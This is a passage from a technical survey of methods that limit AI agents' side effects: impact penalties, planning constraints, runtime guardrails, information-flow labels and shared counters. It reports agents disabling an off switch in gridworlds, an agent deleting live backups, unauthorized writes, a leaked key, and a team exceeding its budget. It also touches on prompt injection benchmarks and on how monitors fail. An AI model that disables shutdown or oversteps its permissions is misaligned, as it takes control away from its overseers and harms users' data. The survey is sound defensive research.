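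The second constraint, restore(C), lets the agent make C false temporarily if C is true again at the end. For example, an agent may decompress old mail files to search them, but should compress them again afterwards. The user's goal takes priority over restore, and dont-disturb takes priority over the goal. The agent may therefore leave a file uncompressed if its orders require that, but it must refuse an order it can't carry out without breaking a dont-disturb constraint.

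Before adding an action to a plan, the planner compares each of the action's effects with each constraint. Suppose the constraint is

dont-disturb(file f exists ∨ f is on tape)

and the planner is considering deleting paper.tex. The deletion makes "paper.tex exists" false, which violates the constraint unless the file is on tape. The planner then has four options:

- Disavow: ignore the conflict if the effect was already true at the start. This fails because paper.tex exists.
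- Confront: if the effect occurs only under some condition, make that condition false. This fails because deletion always removes the file.
- Evade: make sure that the constraint will still be true after the action. The planner can do this by copying paper.tex to tape first.
- Refuse: drop the action and look for another way to free space.

The comparison is fast, taking time proportional to the number of effects multiplied by the size of the constraint.

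### The price of listing every effect

The planner is fast partly because it never derives indirect effects. Weld and Etzioni ban domain axioms, which are general statements such as "a block is clear if nothing is on it", so each action's description must list every change the action makes. If a robot lifts block A off block B, the description must include that B becomes clear, even though this follows from what "clear" means. They acknowledge that this sidesteps the ramification problem and call the requirement "unpalatable", though standard in planning at the time.

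Nobody can write such a list in an open environment. What a deletion destroys depends on what the volume holds and who uses it, so the description would need a separate entry for each circumstance. Someone would also have to review every action whenever the company added a fluent. An omitted effect lets a violation through, just as a missing rule does in an invariant check. The planner also assumes that its information about the starting situation is complete and that nobody else changes anything.

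The idea doesn't depend on the ban, though. The definition of dont-disturb compares situations, so a checker could use causal rules to derive the next state and test the constraint there. But the modeler would still have to know about each dependency.

Someone also has to choose what the agent must not disturb, because protecting everything would stop all useful work. Weld and Etzioni write that making an omelet requires breaking some eggs, and that the question is how many.

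### Counting changed facts or lost goals

In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) let the agent change things but prefer plans with fewer side effects. A fluent side effect is a fact that differs between the start and end of a plan, although the goal didn't require its new value. A fluent-preserving plan has as few of these as possible.

Counting changed facts can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose an agent must free some disk space. It can delete volume V, which holds the company's only backup, B, or four empty test volumes that together are as large as V. Deleting V changes three facts: that V exists, that B is on V, and that B is available. Deleting the test volumes changes four, so the fluent-preserving plan destroys the backup. Giving more weight to backups would correct this, but it would require somebody to list harms again.

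Klassen and colleagues therefore also count what other agents can no longer do. Suppose agent i could achieve a goal G from the starting state. A plan has a goal side effect on i if i can't achieve G from the state in which the plan ends. The plan's score is

the sum of w(G, i) over all pairs (G, i) in H for which i can no longer achieve G,

where H is a list of goals that others might have and w is the weight of each. In the storage example, let H contain one pair, the database engineer and the goal of restoring the customer database, with a weight of 1.

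| Plan | Facts changed | Goals lost | Facts changed, if the backup rule is missing | Goals lost, if the backup rule is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delete V | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| delete four test volumes | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

With a correct model, the harmless plan has the better goal score. If the model lacks the rule that deleting a volume destroys its backups, the plans tie on goal score and the fact count favors deleting V even more strongly. An invariant check with the same gap would only fail to stop the deletion, whereas a planner that minimizes changed facts would favor it, because each omitted effect makes an action appear to change fewer facts.

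In the original example, a robot truck must drive to a factory. It leaves oil on every square it touches, and animals can't cross oil. A beaver might want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon might want to reach a fountain. The direct route blocks all three goals, so it scores 3. The truck can clean up to three squares, and a plan that chooses them well scores 1 because it leaves the tree and the fountain within reach. But the raccoon has to take a different path to the fountain. Klassen and colleagues count such disruptions as policy side effects, and by that measure this plan scores 2.

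To find the best plan, their system lets the truck reach its goal, copies the resulting state, and has each of the other agents try to reach its goals from there. The system penalizes the plan for every failure. In ten test problems, ordinary plans put six goals out of reach, fluent-preserving plans four, and goal-preserving plans one. In one problem, the fluent-preserving plan reduced the number of changed facts from six to two but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left achievable. Finding a goal-preserving plan took between 14 and 97 seconds, compared with about half a second for an ordinary plan.

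A single goal in the list H can cover several harms that a list of harms would have to name separately. "The engineer can restore the database" covers deleting the backup, reformatting its disk and losing its decryption key, provided the model contains those dependencies. But somebody still has to think of the goal, and the method considers only what others could do immediately after the plan ends.

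### Changes in what people know

A goal can remain achievable even when nobody knows how to achieve it. For example, if an agent moves B to another volume without telling anyone, the engineer could still restore the database but may look for B in the wrong place.

*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines an epistemic side effect as a change in someone's knowledge or beliefs that wasn't part of the agent's objective. The change may be a false belief, a loss of knowledge, or even a true belief, as when someone learns about their own surprise party.

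Their method extends Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, who had rewarded an agent partly for the future rewards that others could expect. When a robot finishes its task, it receives

α₁r + γα₂E[V(h, s)]

where r is its own reward for the last step and V(h, s) is what a person can expect to gain from state s after observing history h. E is the average over what the person might want, α₁ and α₂ are weights, and γ discounts the future. The history matters because the same kitchen is less useful to somebody who didn't see the plates move.

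In a simulated kitchen, three robots each took dishes and utensils from two cupboards to cook a meal. One ignored the human and put everything in the corner cupboard, so a human looking for the dishes lost seven extra points. Another considered the human but assumed that the human could see inside closed cupboards. It put everything in the cupboard that would be closest for such a person, so a human looking for the utensils searched the wrong one first. The robot with the new method returned each item to its original place and lost four points by doing so. In another test, it walked around a wet-floor sign that the other two knocked over.

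The human lost nothing in any of the five tests of the new method, including one in which the human followed a simpler routine than the robot had planned for. But the researchers hand-wrote the behaviors that the robot planned for, and how a robot could learn them remains an open problem. The method also counts a false belief only if it lowers the human's expected reward. A storage company could track the most important beliefs directly, with a fluent such as "the engineer knows where B is" that becomes false when an agent moves B without telling anyone.

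### Relative reachability and attainable utility

Two other measures come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Both subtract a penalty for changing the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward as

r − β · d(s; s′)

where r is the task reward, s is the new state, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, and β sets how much change matters. Since this is a penalty and not a ban, a large enough reward can justify breaking eggs for an omelet, while a slightly shorter route can't justify breaking a vase.

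The measure d could be the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. But breaking one vase already makes that impossible, so breaking a hundred more would cost nothing extra. Relative reachability instead measures how much harder it has become to reach each state x in the set of all states S:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

R(s; x) is 1 if the agent is already in x, 0 if it can never get there, and usually smaller when getting there takes more steps. The "max" means that only losses count.

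Attainable utility preservation replaces the states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions in addition to its task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the future reward it could collect under the ith function if it took action a now and then pursued that function as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing, the formulas are

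Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where R is the task reward and λ controls the agent's caution. Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, each worth 1 if the agent does nothing, and one of them is to restore the customer database. Deleting V reduces that goal's value to 0, so the penalty is 1 and the scale is 3. If freeing space earns 0.2 and λ is 0.9, the adjusted reward is 0.2 − 0.9/3 = −0.1. The agent does better by leaving V alone.

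The auxiliary goals don't have to describe harms. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and as few as five were enough to induce careful behavior in small gridworlds (simulations on a board of squares). They explain that many goals depend on the same things, so breaking an expensive machine interferes with every goal that needs it. This is the best evidence that an agent can avoid harm without a list of harms. But a random goal in a gridworld with one crate almost always depends on where the crate is, whereas most random goals in a company with millions of files would have nothing to do with the last backup.

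Attainable utility preservation also penalizes increases in what the agent can achieve. If someone is about to switch an agent off, the agent will be able to achieve more if it disables the switch than if it does nothing. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing increases also makes it harder for the agent to make desirable changes.

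### What to compare the result with

An agent's behavior under such a penalty depends heavily on the baseline.

| Baseline | Comparison | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the world when the agent began | the agent interferes with other people |
| Inaction | the world if the agent had never acted | the agent undoes its own useful work |
| Stepwise inaction | the world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | delayed effects can escape the penalty |

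Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the first two problems in gridworlds with conveyor belts. In one, a belt carries sushi to a hungry person. With the starting-state baseline, agents using either relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt, because eating it is irreversible. In another, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. With the inaction baseline, the agent often collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so keeping it intact counted as a continuing deviation from the baseline.

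The stepwise baseline solved both problems because it penalizes each change once and treats other people's actions as part of the background. To detect delayed effects, the program has to simulate doing nothing for a while, both with and without the latest action, and compare the results. In the disk example, starting a job changes little at first, but some steps later the disk is full in one simulation and empty in the other.

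In tests by Turner and colleagues, attainable utility preservation with this baseline and look-ahead achieved the best outcome in all five gridworlds. With relative reachability and the inaction baseline, the agent failed in two, disabling an off switch in one and putting the vase back in the other. Turner and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the design choices and expected relative reachability to pass if it used the same ones. Krakovna and colleagues found that both measures did well with the stepwise baseline in the sushi, vase and box tests.

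But undoing a change is sometimes right. The restore constraint requires an agent to recompress the files it decompressed, while the stepwise baseline gives it no incentive to. Whether the agent should undo a change depends on whether the user wanted the change. Under the restore constraint, this is inferred from the goal, which works if the goal mentions the change.

Comparing actions with inaction can also let preventable harm happen. Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero, even while a job is filling the disk. The command to stop the job would keep more goals achievable than doing nothing, so attainable utility preservation penalizes it. Relative reachability neither penalizes nor rewards the command. One reply is that preventing harm belongs in the task reward or in an invariant, and that the penalty only has to stop the agent from causing new harm.

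Even that can fail, as in Krakovna and colleagues' example of an agent driving on a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash and any coffee in it would spill anyway, so spilling the coffee adds no penalty. They suggest a better baseline, such as following the road, but acknowledge that it is hard to define one for every task. For the disk, a good baseline would be to send the stop command and wait, but somebody would have to know that a full disk is the danger to choose it.

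Weld and Etzioni considered having agents enforce their constraints on everyone. They expected people to find this extremely annoying, since an agent might tidy up while somebody was still working. It might also neglect useful work in order to watch for dangers.

### Use with language-model agents

In 2025, *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* argued that these measures were limited to simple settings such as gridworlds because they need states the agent can observe. Later work has relaxed this requirement in different ways.

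*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) adapts attainable utility preservation to agents that can't observe everything. The penalty is the average change in the agent's expectations of the auxiliary utilities. Nayebi ranks limiting impact below deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable and telling the truth, but above the task. The paper proves its guarantees, but the agent still needs accurate beliefs. If an agent wrongly expects a deletion to affect only a test environment, as the PocketOS agent apparently did, its expectations about the live system don't change and neither does the penalty.

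Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, avoid modeling the state by replacing the Q-values with scores qᵢ from several overseers, which can be smaller language models. If U is the main agent's own score for an action and a₀ is a cautious baseline action, the system chooses the action with the highest value of

U(s, a) − λ Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

After each action, the system adjusts λ by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is the loss that occurred, α is the acceptable average loss and η is the step size. It becomes more cautious after a bad outcome and less cautious after a series of good ones.

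The tests covered coding tasks and MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures with labels for unethical actions. In one game, the agent's violation rate fell from 21.5% to 12.7% with a target of 15%, and its reward stayed about the same. With a target of 5%, the rate fell to 6.2%, but the average reward also fell, from 54.0 to 39.5.

Overseers have the advantage of general knowledge that no state model contains, but the method still relied on a list of harms in the games, where the baseline was the available action with the fewest violations across 13 predefined categories. The guarantee assumes that the baseline causes no loss, and it limits only the long-run average loss. Overman and Bayati note that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and it would be unacceptable for a company to lose its last backup while λ adjusts.

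A language model could write the state model instead, but its description may not match the intended one. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models could describe simple games in a formal language. Of 135 descriptions, 134 passed the mechanical checks, but only 28 of those matched the reference exactly. In more open-ended situations, four of the five models tended to leave out expected structure. Some mismatches may be reasonable alternatives, and the study didn't measure their effect on reachability scores. But even an otherwise harmless difference in detail can change those scores, because relative reachability gives every state equal weight, so splitting one outcome into ten states gives it ten times the influence.

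### Separating wanted changes from the rest

A measure of change also raises false alarms about changes that are harmless or are the purpose of the task. Two recent benchmarks deal with this by subtracting the changes the task allows.

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) runs agents on copies of office services such as Slack and Google Calendar. It compares the database before and after each task, and the agent fails if it makes any change the task didn't require, except in fields the researchers chose to ignore, such as timestamps. This is close to a dont-disturb constraint on everything else in the database. The comparison leaves out notifications, which the researchers consider irrelevant to the evaluation, although a notification can change what people believe.

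*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) compares the agent's actions, not the resulting states, with a list of permissions. Its measure of collateral damage is

writes the agent made \ writes the task authorized

where a write is an operation that changes something, such as sending an email. Eleven models attempted 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. They made unauthorized writes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, where any write before asking for clarification counted. Without those tasks, the share among successful runs was 4.1%. Unauthorized writes were about twice as common when the target belonged to a series or thread, or had related records in another tool, as when it stood alone.

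These figures measure disobedience rather than harm, since an unauthorized write may do no damage. They can also miss harm caused by an authorized write, which matters more for indirect effects. If a user authorizes the deletion of V, the loss of B doesn't count as collateral damage, because the agent made only the write it had permission to make. A guardrail could run a risky call on a copy of the system first, compare the databases, and block the call if the request doesn't explain every change. This would catch the loss of B if the copy reproduced it. For the PocketOS deletion, the copy would have had to delete a volume's backups along with the volume, as Railway's real system did.

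## Harms that no check of single states can express

Suppose a checker has a perfect effect model, a correct record of the current state and an invariant against every harmful state. It can still approve harmful behavior, because some harms don't consist of reaching a harmful state. A shop might refund the same order twice, or an agent might never send a warning that it owed to customers. To see which of these harms a better check could prevent, we have to look at whole runs, meaning the sequences of states that a system goes through.

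### What a monitor can enforce

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) distinguishes two kinds of condition on a run. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as a system stopping because its programs are all waiting for each other. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as every request getting a response.

The formal difference is whether a finite part of a run can prove a violation. Let σ be an infinite run, σᵢ its first i states, α any finite sequence of states and β any infinite one.

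- P is a safety property if, for every σ that violates P, there is an i such that σᵢβ violates P for every β.
- P is a liveness property if, for every α, there is a β such that αβ satisfies P.

A violation of a safety property therefore happens at a definite moment, and nothing later can repair it. Every invariant is a safety property, because a run violates it at the first state where it is false. A liveness property can still be satisfied at any point in a run, because the response may come however long the customer has waited.

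Alpern and Schneider proved that every condition on single runs combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, the instruction to keep an old backup until a new one is ready requires that the old backup not disappear first (safety) and that the new one eventually be ready (liveness).

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that a monitor that can only watch a system's steps and halt the system before a forbidden one can enforce nothing beyond safety properties. Such a monitor observes only one run, so it has to judge each run by itself. It has no access to future steps, so it can't allow a violation on the chance that later steps will make up for it. It also has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Only safety properties meet all three conditions.

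An invariant check has more information than Schneider's monitor about what the next action will change, but none about what the agent will do afterwards or what would have happened in another run. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) proves a similar limit for guardrails that allow or block tool calls. A guardrail that must stop every violation and never interfere with a compliant run can enforce only safety properties, even if it can replace one call with another.

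If a guardrail is allowed to interfere with compliant runs, it can enforce a stricter safety property that implies the desired condition, as Schneider points out. This causes false alarms, and in the extreme case the guardrail blocks everything.

### A second refund on one order

Suppose a shop allows one refund per order, and its checker's model records only who owns each order and whether it has arrived. In that model, a first and a second refund of the same order start from the same state and end in the same state, so no invariant over those facts can allow the first and block the second.

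We can fix this by adding a fluent that counts the refunds on each order, with the invariant that the count never exceeds 1. If somebody recorded the first refund, an ordinary check predicts a count of 2 for the second and blocks it. Schneider uses the same method for a program that must not send messages after reading a file. A variable starts at 0 and changes to 1 when the program reads a file, and the monitor blocks sending while the variable is 1. LEANGUARD's journal of events serves the same purpose.

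Enlarging the state in this way works for every safety property. A finite part of the run is always enough to prove any violation, so a state that contained the whole history would always show it. The limit is therefore practical and depends on how much history a checker has to store.

Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, applies an exact answer from the theory of automata. A checker may treat two histories as the same if every possible continuation is valid after both or after neither. Suppose an agent has a budget of B tool calls and must complete k tasks before it finishes. The checker then needs to distinguish only

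(B + 1) · 2ᵏ + 2

situations. With 20 calls and three tasks, that makes 170, which a checker can store in nine bits. It can forget the order of the calls and everything else about them. Some conditions need more memory. To cap the daily transfers to each recipient, as in one of Ray's examples, a guardrail needs a separate counter for every recipient and day.

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, tested a running total on an agent that shared details from a user's calendar. Each disclosure was acceptable by itself, but the user had consented to only a limited amount in total. Without a guardrail, the agent, based on Qwen3-30B, exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guardrail that compared each action with the task's purpose, it exceeded the limit in 20 of 60. With a guardrail that added up the disclosures, it never exceeded the limit, and that guardrail blocked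 none of 120 harmless control runs. As in LEANGUARD's first test, the absence of failures is unsurprising because the guardrail's own rule defined a failure. The 20 failures are more informative because they show that checking each action more carefully hardly helps when the harm is in the total.

### A warning that nobody sends

Suppose a company requires its agent to warn customers whenever it discovers that their data has leaked. Every state in which the warning is still missing is acceptable, because the agent might send it next. A fluent called "a warning is due" can record the duty, but no finite run violates the requirement that the agent eventually fulfill it, and adding more information to the state cannot change this.

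Adding a deadline changes the requirement. If the agent must warn customers within an hour, the checker can record when the discovery was made, and a single state then shows whether the hour has passed. The deadline is a safety property, but a guardrail that can only block actions still can't enforce it, because time keeps passing even if the guardrail stops the agent. Schneider makes this point about a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds.

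A guardrail that counts steps instead of seconds doesn't need a clock. It could let the agent make five other calls after discovering the leak and block the sixth unless the agent has warned the customers. But an agent that stops working also satisfies this rule, and the customers never hear about the leak. Schneider describes a similar policy, under which a seller who has received payment may do nothing except deliver. This policy still allows the seller to stop and never deliver.

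The guardrail can guarantee the warning only if it can act itself, for example by sending a prepared message when the hour is nearly over. This is realistic for a standard notice but not for a duty that requires the agent's own work, such as finding out which customers the leak affected.

Sometimes a guardrail can hold back an action until the agent has met the obligation that the action creates. Ray's example is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. A guardrail that decides immediately can't enforce this rule. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it also stops runs in which the confirmation would have followed. A guardrail that can hold the payment could wait for the confirmation and then release both, but this fails if the agent needs the payment receipt to write the confirmation.

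For planned maintenance, a company can also reverse the order and require the agent to notify customers before shutting down a server, which makes the notice an ordinary precondition. It can't do this for a leak that has already happened.

### Leaks and unequal treatment

Some harms cannot be detected from any single run, even a complete one. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) studies conditions on the whole set of runs a system can produce. A property in the earlier sense is a set of acceptable runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable sets of runs. One example is the requirement that the average response time over all runs be at most a second. A slow run is acceptable if enough of the others are fast, so nobody can tell from that run alone whether the system meets the requirement. Another is noninterference, which requires that the actions of users with access to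 secrets not affect what other users see.

In an example from Pandey and colleagues, a user lets a scheduling assistant reveal when they are free, but not why they are busy at other times.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Free slots | the same in both runs | the same in both runs |
| Reason for a busy slot | ordinary meeting | confidential interview |
| Slot offered | 10 | 11 |

Both offers are for free slots, so neither run breaks a rule. But the two situations differ only in the secret reason, so someone who knows how the assistant behaves can learn about the interview from the offer.

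In symbols, let low(t) be the public inputs of run t, D(t) the part of the private information that the assistant may use, and out(t) what it discloses. The condition is that for every two runs t and t′,

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(t) = D(t′), then out(t) = out(t′).

Unequal treatment has the same form. Suppose D(t) contains the facts that ought to decide a refund, and the customer's name is not one of them. The condition then requires the same decision for two customers whose cases differ only in the name.

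Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor of single runs, however intelligent, can't detect any violation of this condition unless it also raises false alarms. Any run agrees with itself, so a system that produced only that run would satisfy the condition. Flagging the run would be a false alarm for that system, so a monitor that never raises false alarms can never flag anything.

The researchers illustrated this with nine language models as judges. When the judges saw the assistant's actions one at a time, eight never blocked the leak in 30 attempts. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked it three times, but it also blocked one of 30 harmless versions. When the same models saw both runs together, eight detected the leak all 30 times, and Llama-4-Maverick detected it 17 times. These results don't show that agents often leak secrets this way. In 80 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the assistant, the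 researchers found no leak, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%.

### Running the system twice

Enlarging the state can remove part of this limit, but only if the enlarged state describes more than one run. Clarkson and Schneider show that if some fixed number k of finite runs is always enough to prove a violation of a hyperproperty, then that hyperproperty becomes an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system running side by side. For the assistant, each state would describe two calendars that differ only in the secret reasons, and the invariant would be that both copies offer the same slot.

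A deployed assistant has only one real calendar, so the guardrail has to create the second run. It could change the reason in a copy of the calendar and run the assistant on that copy before sending the first answer. But a language model's output often varies randomly, so two different offers don't prove a leak. Pandey and colleagues show that for such agents, no finite number of samples can determine with certainty whether there is one.

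A simpler approach is to have the assistant write its offer from a calendar that shows only free and busy times. The reason a time is busy then can't influence the offer, so nobody has to detect whether it did. But the assistant also loses any legitimate benefit of knowing the reason, such as being able to leave time to recover after a difficult meeting.

Unequal treatment is sometimes easier to detect because both cases really occur. A shop can record the relevant facts and the outcome of every refund request. If the agent refuses a request that matches an earlier successful one, the record shows the inconsistency within a single long run. But it doesn't show which decision was wrong, and someone has to specify which facts are relevant. The method also fails if no matching case has come up yet.

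No fixed number of copies is enough to check a limit on average response time, because however slow the observed runs are, enough fast ones could still bring the average down. A company can instead set a maximum for each response, but that rule forbids some slow runs that a limit on the average would allow.

### Tracking labels within one run

A leak is easier to prevent when the secret itself ends up in a public place. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case, observed with Claude 4.5 Haiku. A user asks an agent to start a new project by copying a configuration file from another project, and later asks it to publish the new project on GitHub. The file contains a private key for an online service. The agent copies the file with one tool and publishes it with Git, so the key becomes public even though both tools work as intended.

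A single state can express this harm if a fluent records which files contain the key. Label tracking keeps such fluents up to date. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which every piece of data has a label, such as "public" or "secret", and anything produced from several pieces gets the strictest of their labels. A label can also list the people who may read the data. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text based on both. Before a tool sends data, the system checks that all recipients are on the list.

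Checking noninterference means comparing two runs to see whether the output changes when the secret does. Label tracking replaces that comparison with a check of a single run for any recorded path from the secret to the output. If the system records every path and finds none, the secret can't have influenced the output. But a path doesn't prove influence, so the system may block an output unnecessarily. For example, a summary of a secret report stays labeled secret even if it contains only facts that are already public.

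*ActPlane* (2026) applies labels to programs and files in the operating system. A program that reads a file named .env, where keys are often stored, receives a label that spreads to the files it writes. A rule can then block programs with that label from connecting to outside addresses. This would probably have kept the agent's key off GitHub. But a rule based only on the file's name would also block the project when the copied file contained only harmless settings.

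Adam and colleagues avoid that false alarm with a policy that can change with each call. Their prototype analyzes a tool's code to determine what the tool can affect, then limits each effect to what the current policy allows. In a replay of recorded sessions, it blocked publication of the key but allowed publication of a project with a harmless file, while a sandbox with one fixed policy let the key through. The prototype can also hide the sensitive file from Git so that the rest of the project is still published. However, the test assumed that the source of the policies already had information on whether the file was sensitive, which a person or program has to supply in practice.

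Language models make false alarms more common because nobody can reliably tell which parts of a prompt influenced the answer. The safe assumption is that all of them did. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the result "label explosion", in which all data ends up with every label and the labels become useless.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how labels spread among groups of agents. Each task had 20 tool calls, and they measured the share of calls that introduced a secret label or ran under one. With four sensitive calls and five working agents, sending all messages through a central agent raised this share by about five percentage points compared with direct communication. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents lowered it. But no arrangement prevented the spread completely,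 so a useful system also needs a safe way to remove labels. The simulation involved no language models and doesn't show how many useful tasks a real system would lose.

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, reduces the problem by hiding secret or untrusted data from the main model. That model receives only a variable name, which it can pass to another tool. If the task depends on the contents, a separate model without tools can process them and return an answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no, which reveals at most one bit.

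In 2025, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data that agents read. With the security rules in force, it also completed 8% more tasks with GPT-4o than a simpler label-tracking agent, and 16% more with o1. The benchmark has since become less informative about such defenses. In the evaluation in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), every model resisted all 105 attacks even without enforcement.

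FIDES doesn't prevent leaks through an agent's choices. If an agent calls one tool when a medical test is positive and another when it is negative, an observer can learn the result without seeing any labeled data. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would essentially require banning every publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) takes the stricter approach and proves noninterference for programs in a language designed for agents.

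For the scheduling assistant, labels that follow only copied data miss the leak, because the offer contains no text from the secret reason. But if the labels cover everything the assistant has read, the guardrail blocks every offer, including the harmless ones.

*SPA* (2026) has the agent write a plan, then checks the plan's information flows before the first step runs. If a label would block the last step, the agent can choose a different plan before it has changed anything.

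### Thirty agents and one stock

Suppose 30 sales agents share a stock of 100 units, and each may promise its customers up to 5 units in total. Every agent can pass its own check while together they promise 150 units. According to Schneider, monitors that work side by side enforce exactly the combination of their separate policies, so these 30 checks don't keep the total within 100.

Letting the agents share information in small groups doesn't help either. Any 20 of them can promise at most 100 units, so no group of that size finds a violation. Heng proves that for any fixed group size, there are sets of conditions that every group of that size can satisfy but all the agents together can't.

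The limit disappears once the state includes a shared counter. Each promise adds to the counter, and the invariant is that it never exceeds 100. If every agent asks for 5 units, the first 20 get them and the next is refused. A company could instead give each agent a fixed quota of 3 units, which keeps the total at 90 without communication between agents. But then no agent can promise 5 units, even if the others promise none.

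The counter has to be part of the check, because showing it to the agents is not enough. Heng tested a team of three agents that shared a budget of 20 command runs. The team exceeded the budget in all five trials, and in four of five when the agents could see the current count. When the software around the agents kept the count and refused the 21st command, the team stayed within the budget every time. Five trials are few, but the last result doesn't depend on how the agents behave, because the software enforces the limit.

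The check and the update also have to happen in one step. If the counter is at 95, two agents that read it at the same moment can together take it past the limit, to 105. Database designers have long prevented this either by locking the data while somebody is working with it or by checking before saving that nothing has changed since they read it.

*CoAgent* (2026) argues that both methods fall short for language-model agents. A lock could make the other agents wait while one model runs, and a failed check wastes all the work behind the proposal. It is also hard to list what a proposal depends on. In one of Heng's examples, an agent reads a price for steel and orders at that price several steps later, but in the meantime another agent has made the beam longer. A check of the stock and the budget would still pass, so the system has to record which version of the design the price was for.

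A shared counter has to sit in a system that every transaction passes through. Within one company, that system can be the guardrail. But if agents at 30 investment firms each sell a modest number of the same shares at the same moment, the price may collapse. Each firm's guardrail covers only that firm's sales, so only the stock exchange could count the total.
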